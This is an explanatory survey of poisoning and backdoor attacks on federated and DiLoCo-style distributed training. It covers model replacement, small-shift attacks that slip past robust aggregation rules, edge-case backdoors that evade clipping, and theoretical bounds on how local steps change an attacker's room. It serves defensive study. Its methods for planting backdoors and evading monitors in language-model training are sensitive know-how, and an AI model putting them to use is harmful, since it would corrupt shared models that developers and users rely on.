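They tried it on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes. The second task was predicting the next word in posts on Reddit, a discussion site, with about 83,000 participants and 100 per round. Here the attacker chose a sentence opening, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the word that should follow it. In both tasks the attacker multiplied its update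 by 100. (The image task needed more than ten because the server applied only a tenth of the average change.)

A single malicious update in one round immediately raised the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100%. That accuracy declined over the following rounds, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. Even a poorly chosen backdoor in the word predictor lasted more than 20 rounds. One update could also plant ten backdoors together, each with at least 90% accuracy. Backdoors planted very early in training disappeared quickly, because honest updates at that stage are large and point the same way, so they overwrite the backdoors.

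Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with data poisoning, in which a participant trains on the same backdoor data but does not scale up the result. Over repeated rounds on CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the participants did as well with model replacement as one with 20% did with data poisoning. On the Reddit task, eight malicious participants using model replacement were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper gives two figures for how many participants data poisoning needed to match this, 400 in one place and 2.5% (about 2,000) in another, but both are at least 50 times as many.

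In the image task, honest participants made two passes over their data at a learning rate of 0.1, while the attacker made six, starting at 0.05 and cutting the rate tenfold after every two passes. With batches of 64 images, this meant about 60 local steps instead of 20. The small steps keep X close to θ, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that slower training also made the backdoor last longer.

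FedAvg lets each participant choose its data, step size and number of steps, so a malicious one can adjust them until the backdoor works. When workers share gradients at every step, each is supposed to send one gradient, computed at θ on one batch, so sending the result of sixty carefully tuned steps would violate the protocol.

At H = 1, a Byzantine worker could still take the 60 steps in private and send the result as if it were a gradient. If the server averages whatever it receives, the attack works just as well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe as trivial to backdoor one form of gradient sharing, in which the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model. Local training makes the attack harder to detect, because a server that receives the result of many unseen steps on unknown data has little basis for rejecting any particular result.

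Their tests show how much cover honest participants can give a malicious one. They ran 100 more rounds on an image classifier that was already 91% accurate and measured each participant's model before averaging. Of the 100 honest participants, 28 submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Training at a high learning rate on an uneven mix of classes had made these individual models useless, although the averaged model was fine. A server that rejected inaccurate models would therefore have rejected some from honest participants. The experiments did not vary the honest participants' H, so they cannot show how quickly this cover grows with the number of local steps.

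Bagdasaryan and colleagues described two ways to hide a scaled-up update, whose length should otherwise make it easy to spot. The attacker can add a term to its training loss that measures how unusual the server's detector would rate the model, and so train a backdoored model that scores as normal. Several malicious participants can also split one large update between them. With five attackers among 100 participants in a round, each sent an update of normal length, and the backdoor still reached 50% accuracy. In many federated systems the server cannot inspect individual updates, because a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals only their sum.

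Robust rules had drawbacks. Krum made the attack easier because it selects a single model, and an attacker who submits a backdoored model very close to θ has a good chance of being chosen without scaling anything. The median blocks model replacement, but it lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attacker present. The participants' data differed, and the median discarded much of what was particular to each participant.

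Later researchers have doubted how practical the attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than steady poisoning over many rounds, because the attacker has to act when the model is close to convergence. That requirement is a serious obstacle for one phone among millions, which cannot choose when the server selects it, but a smaller one for a DiLoCo worker, which takes part in every round.

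### Attacks inside the honest spread

A rule that accepts honest updates must also accept false updates that lie equally close to the rest. Several attacks from 2018 onwards exploited this. Instead of sending the huge vectors used in model replacement, the attackers kept their updates within the normal variation among honest ones and tried to do as much harm as possible within that limit.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out that honest updates lie far from their average in models with many parameters, which leaves an attacker room to make a large change. Suppose each parameter of an honest update differs from the honest average by a random amount with standard deviation σ. With d parameters, the whole update lies about σ√d from the average. For a million parameters that is 1,000σ, even though hardly any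 single parameter is off by more than a few σ. An attacker can copy the honest average in every parameter but one and shift that one by 1,000σ, and its update will be as close to the average as an honest one.

A malicious worker can get past rules such as Krum, which compare whole vectors, by making a large shift in a single parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the shift such rules let through grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of parameters. Their own rule, Bulyan, first applies Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible updates, then takes a kind of trimmed mean of the set for each parameter, which removes the large shift. They proved that the shift an attacker can still make shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f malicious ones, so less than a quarter of the workers can be malicious.

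Working parameter by parameter can produce a large total error in high dimensions, because small errors add up. An error of size e in each of a million parameters gives an error vector of length 1,000e. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without further assumptions about the honest gradients, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters.

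*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker shifts every parameter by a small multiple z of its standard deviation, always in a consistent direction. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are malicious and all send the same value. They are two short of a majority, so their false value becomes the median if two honest workers' values lie even further out. Two workers in 50 are 4%, and 4% of values in a normal distribution lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker sets z to 1.75. (Counting the two among only the 26 honest workers would give about 1.43.) The attacker does not need to see anyone else's update, because it first trains its own workers honestly and estimates the averages and standard deviations from them.

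Baruch and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 51 workers that all had the same kind of data. In the first column of results below, about 20% of the workers were malicious and tried to ruin the CIFAR-10 model, with z = 1. In the other columns, 24% were malicious and tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image, with z = 0.2. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model was 59.6% accurate.

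| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy, z = 1 | Accuracy on clean images, z = 0.2 | Triggered images given the attacker's label, z = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The undefended average did best in every column. When a fifth of the workers shift their values by one σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ, because the honest majority dilutes the attack. The robust rules dilute it less because they discard some of the honest values. However, a single long vector still defeats plain averaging. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses could have one worker send such a vector and the rest make small shifts. With stronger settings, their own attack also made the backdoor work on every triggered MNIST image under plain averaging.

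A simplified calculation shows why Krum does so badly. If the noise in each of the d parameters is independent with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². A malicious update shifted from the honest mean by one σ in every parameter is also at a squared distance of about 2dσ² from each honest update, with dσ² coming from the honest worker's noise and dσ² from the shift. But the malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero. With 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, Krum adds up the 37 smallest squared distances from each update to the others. For a malicious update, 11 of these are zero and 26 are about 2dσ². For an honest update, all 37 are about 2dσ². Krum selects the update with the lowest total, so the server applies a malicious one.

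*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argued that the existing guarantees were not enough to ensure that training makes progress. Most proofs showed only that the server's result lies within some distance of the true gradient. When the true gradient is short, a vector can be that close to it and still point in the opposite direction. The result must also point broadly the same way as the true gradient, meaning their inner product must not be negative, or the step will tend to raise the loss.

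In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. That value came from an honest worker and is only 0.2 from the honest average, but it has the wrong sign, so the model moves the wrong way. Xie and colleagues proved that attackers one short of a majority can give the median the wrong sign whenever every entry of the true gradient is small enough compared with the noise. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, entries below about 0.29 standard deviations are small enough. The gradient shrinks as the model improves, so training eventually reaches that point if the noise persists.

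They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, starting the attack after the model had made some progress. The attackers averaged the honest gradients, reversed the sign and multiplied the result by a factor ε. With 12 attackers, training under the median failed for positive values of ε. With 11 attackers, Krum failed when ε was 1 or less but withstood the attack when ε was large. Xie and colleagues note that Blanchard and colleagues had tried a similar attack on Krum with a very long reversed vector, which Krum can withstand. The attackers made up nearly half of the workers and could read every honest gradient, so the tests show what is possible under the usual threat model rather than what a typical intruder could do.

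In each of these attacks, the more honest updates differ from one another, the further a malicious worker can deviate without being excluded. In a test with no defence, Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on the harder CIFAR-10. They say workers soon agree on the direction when the task is easy, so one standard deviation is a short distance. A defender can limit the attacker by making honest workers agree more closely, for example with larger batches, but not by setting a stricter cut-off, which would exclude honest workers too. More local steps would help the attacker if they spread honest updates further apart relative to their average, a question that theorists took up after 2020.

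### The dispute over norm bounding

Norm bounding is the simplest defence and directly prevents model replacement, which depends on one very long update. If honest updates have a length of about 1 and the server sets the maximum length S to 1, an attacker who needs an update of length 100 can deliver only a hundredth of that change in one round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that this was enough. They tested clipping with a little random noise, a combination from privacy research, in rounds of 1,000 participants. The attacker kept its updates within the clipping limit, which the server announces to everyone. The backdoor still worked for some trigger sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants. With a clipping limit of 15, five of the ten sentences tested needed a larger update than the server allowed. Lower limits and stronger noise stopped the attack, but they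 also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). In their experiments on handwritten characters, norm clipping with a small amount of noise mitigated the attacks without hurting overall performance. They also found that, without defences, an attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious participants and the complexity of the backdoor task.

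Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) with edge-case backdoors. These use inputs that are easy to recognise but rare in the training data, such as photographs of aeroplanes in one airline's colours, which the backdoored model labels as trucks. Honest participants hold few or no such images, so their updates do little to correct the false label. Changing the model's behaviour on these images also requires only a small change to its parameters. During local training, the attacker can repeatedly pull its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model, so that clipping leaves its update unchanged.

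Bagdasaryan and colleagues' measurements support the point about rare inputs. Their attacker needed an update of length 53.3 to make "delicious" follow "is", a very common word. The length fell to 45.7 for "looks" and 26.7 for "tastes", the rarest of the three in their data.

The two sides of this dispute largely tested different attacks. Clipping prevents one participant from replacing the model in a single round, and it makes backdoors on common inputs harder to plant. It does much less against an attacker who works over many rounds and targets inputs that honest workers have no data for. The server also can't set the clipping limit S freely, because a limit well below the length of honest updates slows down honest training. Suppose that doubling H makes honest updates one and a half times as long, and the server raises S to match. A malicious worker can then send updates one and a half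 times as long, but in half as many rounds, so the total length it can send over the run falls by a quarter.

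## 2021 to 2026: theory on whether more local steps help the attacker

The attacks of 2018 and 2019 hid false updates within the differences among honest workers' updates. Whether more local steps help the attacker therefore depends on how they change those differences, and two theoretical results seem to conflict. Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, proved a bound in which the error that remains after long training grows in proportion to H, the number of local steps. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved a bound in which part of that error shrinks in proportion to 1/H and the rest does not depend on H.

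Both results concern federated averaging with SGD for the local steps and a robust rule on the server. They use the same few quantities, under different names:

- N = HT is the number of local steps each worker takes in a run of T rounds, and η is again the local learning rate.
- σ² is the gradient noise, the expected squared distance between a worker's gradient on a random batch and the exact gradient of its own loss.
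- ζ² is the heterogeneity, the squared distance between the exact gradient of one worker's loss and the average of all of them. Data and Diggavi limit it for every worker, Allouah and colleagues only on average over the honest ones.
- L is the smoothness of the loss. When the parameters move a distance r, the gradient changes by at most L r.

The lasting error is the squared length of the gradient of the average loss after long training. It would be zero if training settled at an optimum.

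### A bound that grows with H

Data and Diggavi believed theirs was the first useful analysis of SGD with both local steps and Byzantine workers. In their algorithm, the server divides each worker's change by η to get the sum of the worker's H gradients. It then looks for directions in which these sums vary more than honest sums should, discards the sums responsible, and averages the rest. The theorem allows somewhat less than a third of the workers to be malicious.

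The filter needs a figure for how much honest sums can vary, and most of the technical work goes into finding one. Data and Diggavi proved that, with high probability, a large subset of the honest sums has a variance in every direction of at most the order of

H² (A σ² + ζ²)

where A is a factor that grows with the number of parameters per worker. The filter's squared error is at most this quantity times roughly the share of malicious workers. They then followed that error through training and arrived at a lasting error of the order of

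H (A σ² + ζ²)

At face value, a run with H = 500 could end up with 500 times the lasting error of a run with H = 1.

The bound is too loose to predict the error of a real language model. Its factor A contains 1 + 3d/2n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of workers taking part in the round. With a billion parameters and eight workers, that is nearly 190 million. At least some of the bound's growth with H also has nothing to do with malicious workers, because the terms 11Hσ² and 36Hζ² remain even if every worker is honest. Allouah and colleagues point out that their analysis recovers the standard guarantee for FedAvg when nobody attacks, while Data and Diggavi's leaves an error proportional to H.

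### A bound that shrinks with H

Allouah and colleagues did not tie their result to one filter. They assume that the rule F meets a condition like the one Boudou and colleagues use, whichever n − f of the n updates are honest:

‖F(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) − Δ̄‖² ≤ κ V

Here V is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean Δ̄, so it includes the variance in all directions, not just the direction with the most.

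In the earlier example with five workers, the honest values were 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, with an average of 0.4, so V is 0.065. The trimmed mean returned 0.267, a squared error of about 0.018, so its κ must be at least 0.27. The plain average has no finite κ. In general, the smallest κ any rule can have is of the order of f/n, and the trimmed mean achieves this order.

With a robust rule and a learning rate of at most 1/(16LH), Allouah and colleagues proved that the lasting error due to Byzantine workers is at most

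165 κ (σ²/H + 6ζ²)

The constants are probably far too large, but the dependence on H is informative. If σ² is 100 times ζ², the bracket is 106ζ² at H = 1, 16ζ² at H = 10 and 7ζ² at H = 100. Raising H to 500 only lowers it to 6.2ζ², because by then nearly all of the remainder comes from differences in the workers' data.

The proof has three main steps:

1. It bounds how far honest workers' models spread during a round. Their average squared distance from their mean is at most 3Hη²σ² + 18H²η²ζ². The noise part grows with H and the heterogeneity part with H², because independent noise partly cancels while a consistent difference in the data keeps adding up.
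2. It multiplies that spread by κ, which gives the largest squared error the attackers can cause in one round.
3. It compares the error with the progress that honest workers make. H steps at learning rate η move the model by about Hη times the gradient, so the proof divides the squared error by (Hη)². That leaves κ(3σ²/H + 18ζ²), and a further factor of 55 from the rest of the argument gives the bound above.

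The bound falls because the progress per round grows faster than the noise does.

More local steps per round can also help the defender when the server samples only some of the workers each round. Malicious workers can dictate the result of any round in which they form a majority, and more local steps leave fewer rounds in which that could happen. Suppose one worker in ten is malicious and a worker taking part in every round would take 50,000 local steps. By Allouah and colleagues' formula, sampling 35 workers per round is enough to keep an honest majority in every round with 99% probability when H = 1. At H = 100 there are only 500 rounds, and 26 workers are enough. This matters mainly for runs with many more participants than DiLoCo, whose few clusters all take part in every round.

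### Why the bounds disagree

The learning rate cannot explain why the two results differ, because both analyses shrink it as 1/H. Allouah and colleagues' condition forces this scaling, and they stress that the benefit they find depends on choosing the rate carefully. Data and Diggavi set η to exactly 1/(8HL). The condition still matters a great deal for applying either result.

Comparing the proofs suggests two other causes. One is how they treat noise within a round. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), an earlier version of the work that contains the full argument, bounds the variance of a sum of H gradients by H²σ², as if the noise in every step could point the same way. Allouah and colleagues use the fact that each new batch's noise averages to zero regardless of what came before, so the variance grows only as Hσ². At H = 100, that is 100σ²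 instead of 10,000σ², ignoring constants.

The other cause is how the proofs compare the attackers' error with honest progress. For a strongly convex loss, each honest step shrinks the distance to the optimum by a small fraction. The filter's error enters once per round, but Data and Diggavi compare it with the shrinkage from only the last local step. A whole round provides about H times as much shrinkage, so comparing the error with all of it would reduce the resulting penalty by about the same factor.

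| Part of the lasting error | Data and Diggavi | After weighing the error against the whole round | After also letting the noise cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise | H σ² | σ² | σ²/H |
| Heterogeneity | H ζ² | ζ² | ζ² |

The last column has the same form as Allouah and colleagues' bound. At H = 500, the noise terms in the two papers differ by a factor of 250,000. Both results can be correct because each is only an upper bound on the error.

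A lower bound, meaning an error that some attack can always cause, would settle the matter. Allouah and colleagues note that earlier lower bounds, including one by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, extend easily to local steps and give an error of the order of (f/n)(σ²/H + ζ²). Their own upper bound matches this with the best possible κ. So for this family of algorithms, with the learning rate reduced in proportion to 1/H, the noise part of the attackers' lasting damage falls as H rises.

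That cut limits client drift. If two workers have the same loss and a gap r between their models, their gradients differ by at most Lr, so one step widens the gap by at most ηLr. If η is 1/(16LH), the gap can grow by at most about 6% over the whole round, whatever H is. If η stays at 1/(16L) while H rises to 100, the worst-case bound on growth is about 430-fold. With a convex loss, SGD steps at this learning rate never widen the gap, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so the bound would no longer rule out large gaps.

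### Small pushes over many rounds

The floor comes from a simple weakness in rules that look at one round at a time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, considered any procedure whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names in every round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all qualify, since none of them keeps track of who sent what. For every such procedure, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that there is a strongly convex problem, with all workers drawing on the same data, on which the final loss exceeds the optimum by at least the order of

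δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of malicious workers and μ is here the minimum curvature of the loss, not a momentum setting. More rounds do not remove this error.

Attackers can shift the model with pushes too small to detect in any one round. Suppose noise gives one parameter of an honest message a standard deviation of s, and a malicious worker adds 0.2s in the same direction every round. After 10,000 rounds, the pushes add up to 2,000s, while the worker's ordinary noise adds up to only about 100s because most of it cancels.

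A server that kept a running total for each worker would measure a deviation of 20 standard deviations. As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. With a momentum of 0.9 and independent noise, this cuts the standard deviation of honest messages to about 23% of what it was, so the same push stands out much more. They prove that training converges when the server uses a suitable robust rule to combine these averages. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) agrees that less noise leaves an attack less room, but presents a redesigned attack that gets past the particular clipping rule Karimireddy and colleagues use.

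Local steps do some of this averaging before the worker sends its message. Take the same run of 10,000 steps with H = 100, and assume that the noise in each step is independent. Each message now has a standard deviation of 10s. A push of 0.2 standard deviations is therefore 2s, which adds up to 200s over 100 rounds, a tenth of what the attacker achieved at H = 1. To move the parameter by 2,000s, the attacker would have to push by 20s per round, or two standard deviations.

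A server with no memory is therefore better off at H = 100. A server that adds up each worker's messages gains nothing from the larger H, since a total push of 2,000s stands out by 20 standard deviations in both cases. Allouah and colleagues left out worker momentum because a phone may take part in only a few rounds and so have few earlier gradients to average. A DiLoCo server could keep the records that worker momentum needs. DiLoCo's outer momentum can't replace worker momentum, because it averages over time only after the workers' updates have been combined.

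The theorem applies only if there are at least 4(1 + log t) malicious workers, where t is the number of rounds. With natural logarithms, this is at least 23 malicious workers for 100 rounds and 41 for 10,000. The attack may well work with fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it for small runs, such as one with eight workers.

### A rough estimate at a fixed learning rate

Neither bound covers a developer who raises H and leaves the learning rate alone. A back-of-the-envelope estimate can fill some of the gap, though it is not a published result. Suppose each worker takes N local steps of SGD at a fixed η, and a malicious worker pushes the same way in every round, as far as the honest spread allows. Its total room is the honest spread in one round multiplied by the N/H rounds, leaving out a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. The spread has several parts:

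- **Noise.** H independent errors of size ησ add up to about ησ√H per round. Over the run, the room is ησN/√H.
- **Heterogeneity.** A constant difference of ηζ per step adds up to ηζH per round. Over the run, the room is ηζN, whatever H is.
- **Drift.** After j steps, workers with different data have moved about ηζj apart, which can change their gradients by up to Lηζj. Adding this up over a round gives up to the order of η²LζH(H − 1), and over the run η²LζN(H − 1).

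As H rises from 1 to 500, the room that noise gives the attacker shrinks by a factor of about 22, the room from heterogeneity stays the same, and the room from drift grows from zero to about 500η²LζN. Which change matters most depends on the parameter values. The table uses N = 10,000, η = 0.001, σ = 1 and ζ = 0.1, and compares a smooth loss (L = 1) with one whose gradient can change ten times as fast (L = 10).

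| H | Noise | Heterogeneity | Drift, L = 1 | Drift, L = 10 | Total, L = 1 | Total, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 |

With L = 1, the attacker has less room at every step up in H. With L = 10, it has the least room somewhere around H = 60, and by H = 500 it has regained a good part of what it lost. (Noise also causes some drift, which the table leaves out. It would add about 0.2 to the total for L = 1 in the last row, and 2.2 for L = 10.)

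Large batches change the comparison because they leave little noise for local steps to cancel. If they cut σ to 0.1, the total at H = 1 is only 2.0. At H = 500, it is about 1.5 with L = 1 and 6.0 with L = 10, so going from 1 to 500 local steps triples the attacker's room when L = 10.

The ratio of drift to heterogeneity is about ηLH. Allouah and colleagues' condition that η be at most 1/(16LH) keeps this ratio to about 1/16 or less, so drift can add only about 6% to the room that heterogeneity already gives the attacker. A developer who violates the condition loses the guarantee that more local steps help the defender, but does not necessarily help the attacker.

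The drift term is also an upper bound. In the earlier example with two workers and one parameter, each worker's gradient shrank as it approached its own optimum, so drift made the gap between the workers smaller than a constant difference in gradients would have. Drift widens the gap only where the loss curves downward, or where the workers move into regions with quite different slopes.

The estimate also assumes that the honest workers don't pull the model back between pushes. In a real run they would, at least partly, because their updates move the model toward lower loss. The estimate applies to a server that judges updates by how spread out the honest ones are, not to one with a fixed limit on update length.

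### Tests with more local steps

Allouah and colleagues tested their prediction on two image tasks, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Of the 150 clients, 30 were malicious on FEMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. They varied H from 5 to 35 and cut the local learning rate in proportion to 1/H, as the theorem requires. They tested four attacks: the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, the reversed average of Xie and colleagues, simple sign reversal, and "mimic", in which attackers copy an honest client so that its data count too heavily.

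More local steps raised accuracy against the stronger attacks, as the theory predicts. But the comparison fixed the number of rounds, at 500 for FEMNIST and 1,500 for CIFAR-10, and let the amount of computing vary. A client computed seven times as many gradients per round at H = 35 as at H = 5. With the learning rate cut as 1/H, those gradients act much like one gradient from a batch seven times as large, and researchers already knew that larger batches weaken these attacks. The experiment supports the claim that averaging more gradients per message helps the defender, but it does not show that a developer who can compute only a fixed number of gradients should use fewer, longer rounds.

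Besides the lasting error, the full version of Allouah and colleagues' bound has terms that shrink as training goes on. One is proportional to 1/T and, since T = N/H, to H/N, so raising H from 1 to 100 with a fixed budget N makes it 100 times as large. The main noise term that shrinks does not depend on H if every worker takes part. The bound therefore suggests that a larger H lowers the lasting error, but that training needs more gradients to reach it, so a short run may stop too early to benefit.

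*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a system in which workers exchange models with a few randomly chosen others. On CIFAR-10, three local steps per exchange did better than one, and accuracy passed 75% much sooner. Here too, taking three steps triples the training done per exchange, so some improvement would be expected even without an attacker.

A test by Sun and colleagues in October 2026 is closer to isolating the effect of drift. Their defence, FUSE, keeps 20 labelled examples of each class on the server and uses them to compute one reference direction per class. It then approximates each client's update as a weighted sum of these directions, with no negative weights. The residual is the share of the update's squared length that this sum does not account for, and FUSE treats an update with a large residual as suspicious.

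FUSE was designed for a single local step. Its reference directions come from gradients at the shared model, but after the first step, workers compute gradients at local models that the server never receives. An honest update from several steps may therefore fit the reference directions less well, and the server may have to accept larger residuals from every worker.

Sun and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with one, two and five local steps. Accuracy under the most damaging of their seven attacks in each case was 92.35%, 91.33% and 91.45%, respectively. Each client used all its data in every step, so there was no sampling noise for the extra steps to cancel, only heterogeneity and drift. By the estimate above, extra local steps should not help the defender here, and they did not. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, and two steps did slightly worse than five. With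 a single random seed, that difference could easily be chance. The residual also measures distance from the server's reference directions, not the distance between honest clients, so even a clear rise in it would not prove that honest clients had moved further apart.

### Which assumptions fail for DiLoCo

The theorems assume that the local steps use SGD, but DiLoCo's workers use AdamW. Multiplying the loss by ten would multiply every gradient by ten, along with σ, ζ and L. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the workers' updates would hardly change, yet Allouah and colleagues' bound on the squared gradient would be 100 times as large. A theory that covers honest workers' AdamW updates would have to measure noise and heterogeneity after AdamW rescales the gradients.

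Workers' updates also differ because each worker carries over its own running averages from earlier rounds, which neither σ² nor ζ² describes. Independent noise should partly cancel over many AdamW steps, so the relative spread may still fall, but neither theorem proves this.

The learning-rate condition is an even bigger obstacle. At H = 500, Allouah and colleagues require η to be at most 1/(8,000L), compared with 1/(16L) at H = 1. In DiLoCo, H and the inner learning rate are separate settings, and a developer who raises H to save communication has good reason not to lower the learning rate this much. Doing so would cancel the extra distance that the extra steps cover, so training would need about as many synchronizations as before. Local steps make each message less noisy in the theory, whereas DiLoCo uses them to make more progress per message. The product ηLH is therefore the quantity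 to watch, though L is hard to measure for a large network and changes during training.

DiLoCo also applies Nesterov momentum on the server, which Allouah and colleagues' algorithm does not. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) analyses a method that combines this momentum with robust aggregation. It finds that no choice of learning rate or momentum can remove one part of the error, which consists of the aggregation rule's worst-case error multiplied by the noise and by the heterogeneity. For Krum on MNIST, that worst-case factor rose from 10.5 to 18 when the malicious share went from 30% to 40%. Larger batches on honest workers lowered the noise part, but tuning the outer optimizer could not.

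Other differences favour DiLoCo. If a developer shuffles the training text before dividing it among the workers, ζ² is close to zero, and the part of the bound that never shrinks nearly disappears. More local steps may also make the noise less lopsided and extreme values less frequent. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that rules such as the median can fail even without an attacker when the noise has either of these problems, which they say is typical of language tasks. In one of their examples, the true average is 1.5 but the median settles at about 1.26, however many workers there are. If each worker first averaged 100 independent draws from that distribution, most of the workers' values, and their median, would be within about 0.1 of 1.5. Local steps average gradients in a similar way, as long as the model doesn't move too far during the round.

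All of these results concern attackers who want to stop the model from learning. They bound the gradient or the loss on the honest workers' data. A backdoor need not affect either, so even a perfect σ²/H guarantee would not rule one out. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly treat backdoors as a separate problem.

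## 2023 to 2026: DiLoCo and the weight of one malicious update

DiLoCo's outer momentum, like the block momentum of 2016, keeps applying each update for many rounds after the server receives it. A false update can therefore do most of its damage after the worker that sent it has left the run. The amount of damage depends on the outer optimizer's settings, the number of workers and how strongly honest training corrects the model.

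### The algorithm

Douillard and colleagues give each worker its own shard of the training text. The server holds the shared model θ, which may start out random or partly trained, and a momentum vector v, which starts at zero. A round then goes as follows:

1. Every worker copies θ.
2. Each worker takes H local steps with AdamW, drawing a fresh batch from its shard at each step, and ends at θᵢ.
3. Each worker sends its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
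4. The server averages the pseudo-gradients to get Δ̄.
5. The server adds the average to its momentum vector and moves the model.
6. The server sends the new θ to every worker.

Step 5 uses Nesterov momentum. In the form that common machine-learning libraries use, this is

v ← μ v + Δ̄

θ ← θ − α (Δ̄ + μ v)

where μ is the outer momentum and α the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and α = 0.7 and kept these values throughout their experiments.

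Several older methods are special cases of DiLoCo. Setting μ = 0 and α = 1 gives the outer step of federated averaging. Setting H = 1 and using SGD for the local steps gives large-batch training. Running a single round gives the one-shot averaging of 2010.

DiLoCo does not inspect the messages that workers send or limit their length. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) clip the gradients inside each worker to a length of 1, but do not clip the pseudo-gradients that the workers send. Because the clipping happens inside the worker, a malicious worker can skip it.

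An honest worker's update has a rough size limit, because AdamW usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. Douillard and colleagues used an inner learning rate of 0.0004, so 500 steps can move a parameter by about 0.2 at most. A server could reject anything larger, but 0.2 exceeds most weights in a typical language model, so this would stop only crude attacks. Raising the number of local steps, H, raises the limit and reduces the number of rounds by the same factor, so the total distance the limit allows over a run doesn't depend on H.

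A fixed limit on message length also becomes looser as training goes on. The inner learning rate falls, which makes honest messages shorter, while the outer learning rate stays the same. If honest messages late in the run are a fifth as long as at the start, a limit set at the start lets through false messages five times as long as honest ones.

### The 2023 experiments

The main test started with a model of 150 million parameters that had already been through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Eight workers then trained it on C4, a large collection of web text. Each worker took 64,000 local steps, in 128 rounds of 500, on a shard with its own kind of text. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 15 tokens.

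| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Synchronizations | Training time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, averaging gradients at every step | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight workers | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 0 | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data-parallel training with the same compute, while communicating 500 times less. A single worker taking eight times as many steps did better still, but needed eight times as long. These training times exclude communication time, which over a slow link would greatly slow training that averages at every step.

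Each batch contained 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each message reflected a worker's training on about 262 million tokens. The server received only 1,024 messages in the whole run.

Douillard and colleagues also varied H from 50 to 2,000. Perplexity was 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50, and going below 500 brought little improvement. A developer could therefore shorten rounds for security without losing model quality, and might improve it slightly, but H = 50 requires ten times as much communication as H = 500.

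Adding workers is a defence because it shrinks each one's share of the average. Going from eight workers to 64 cuts one worker's share from 12.5% to 1.6%, but it takes eight times the compute if every new worker brings its own, and it barely improves the model. Perplexity was 15.02 with eight workers, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64.

The number of workers can also change during a run. In one set of tests, it rose from one to eight or fell from eight to one, and the final model's quality depended mainly on total compute, not on when the workers were present. A malicious worker's influence does depend on timing, because it controls the entire update when it is alone but only an eighth of the average when seven others take part.

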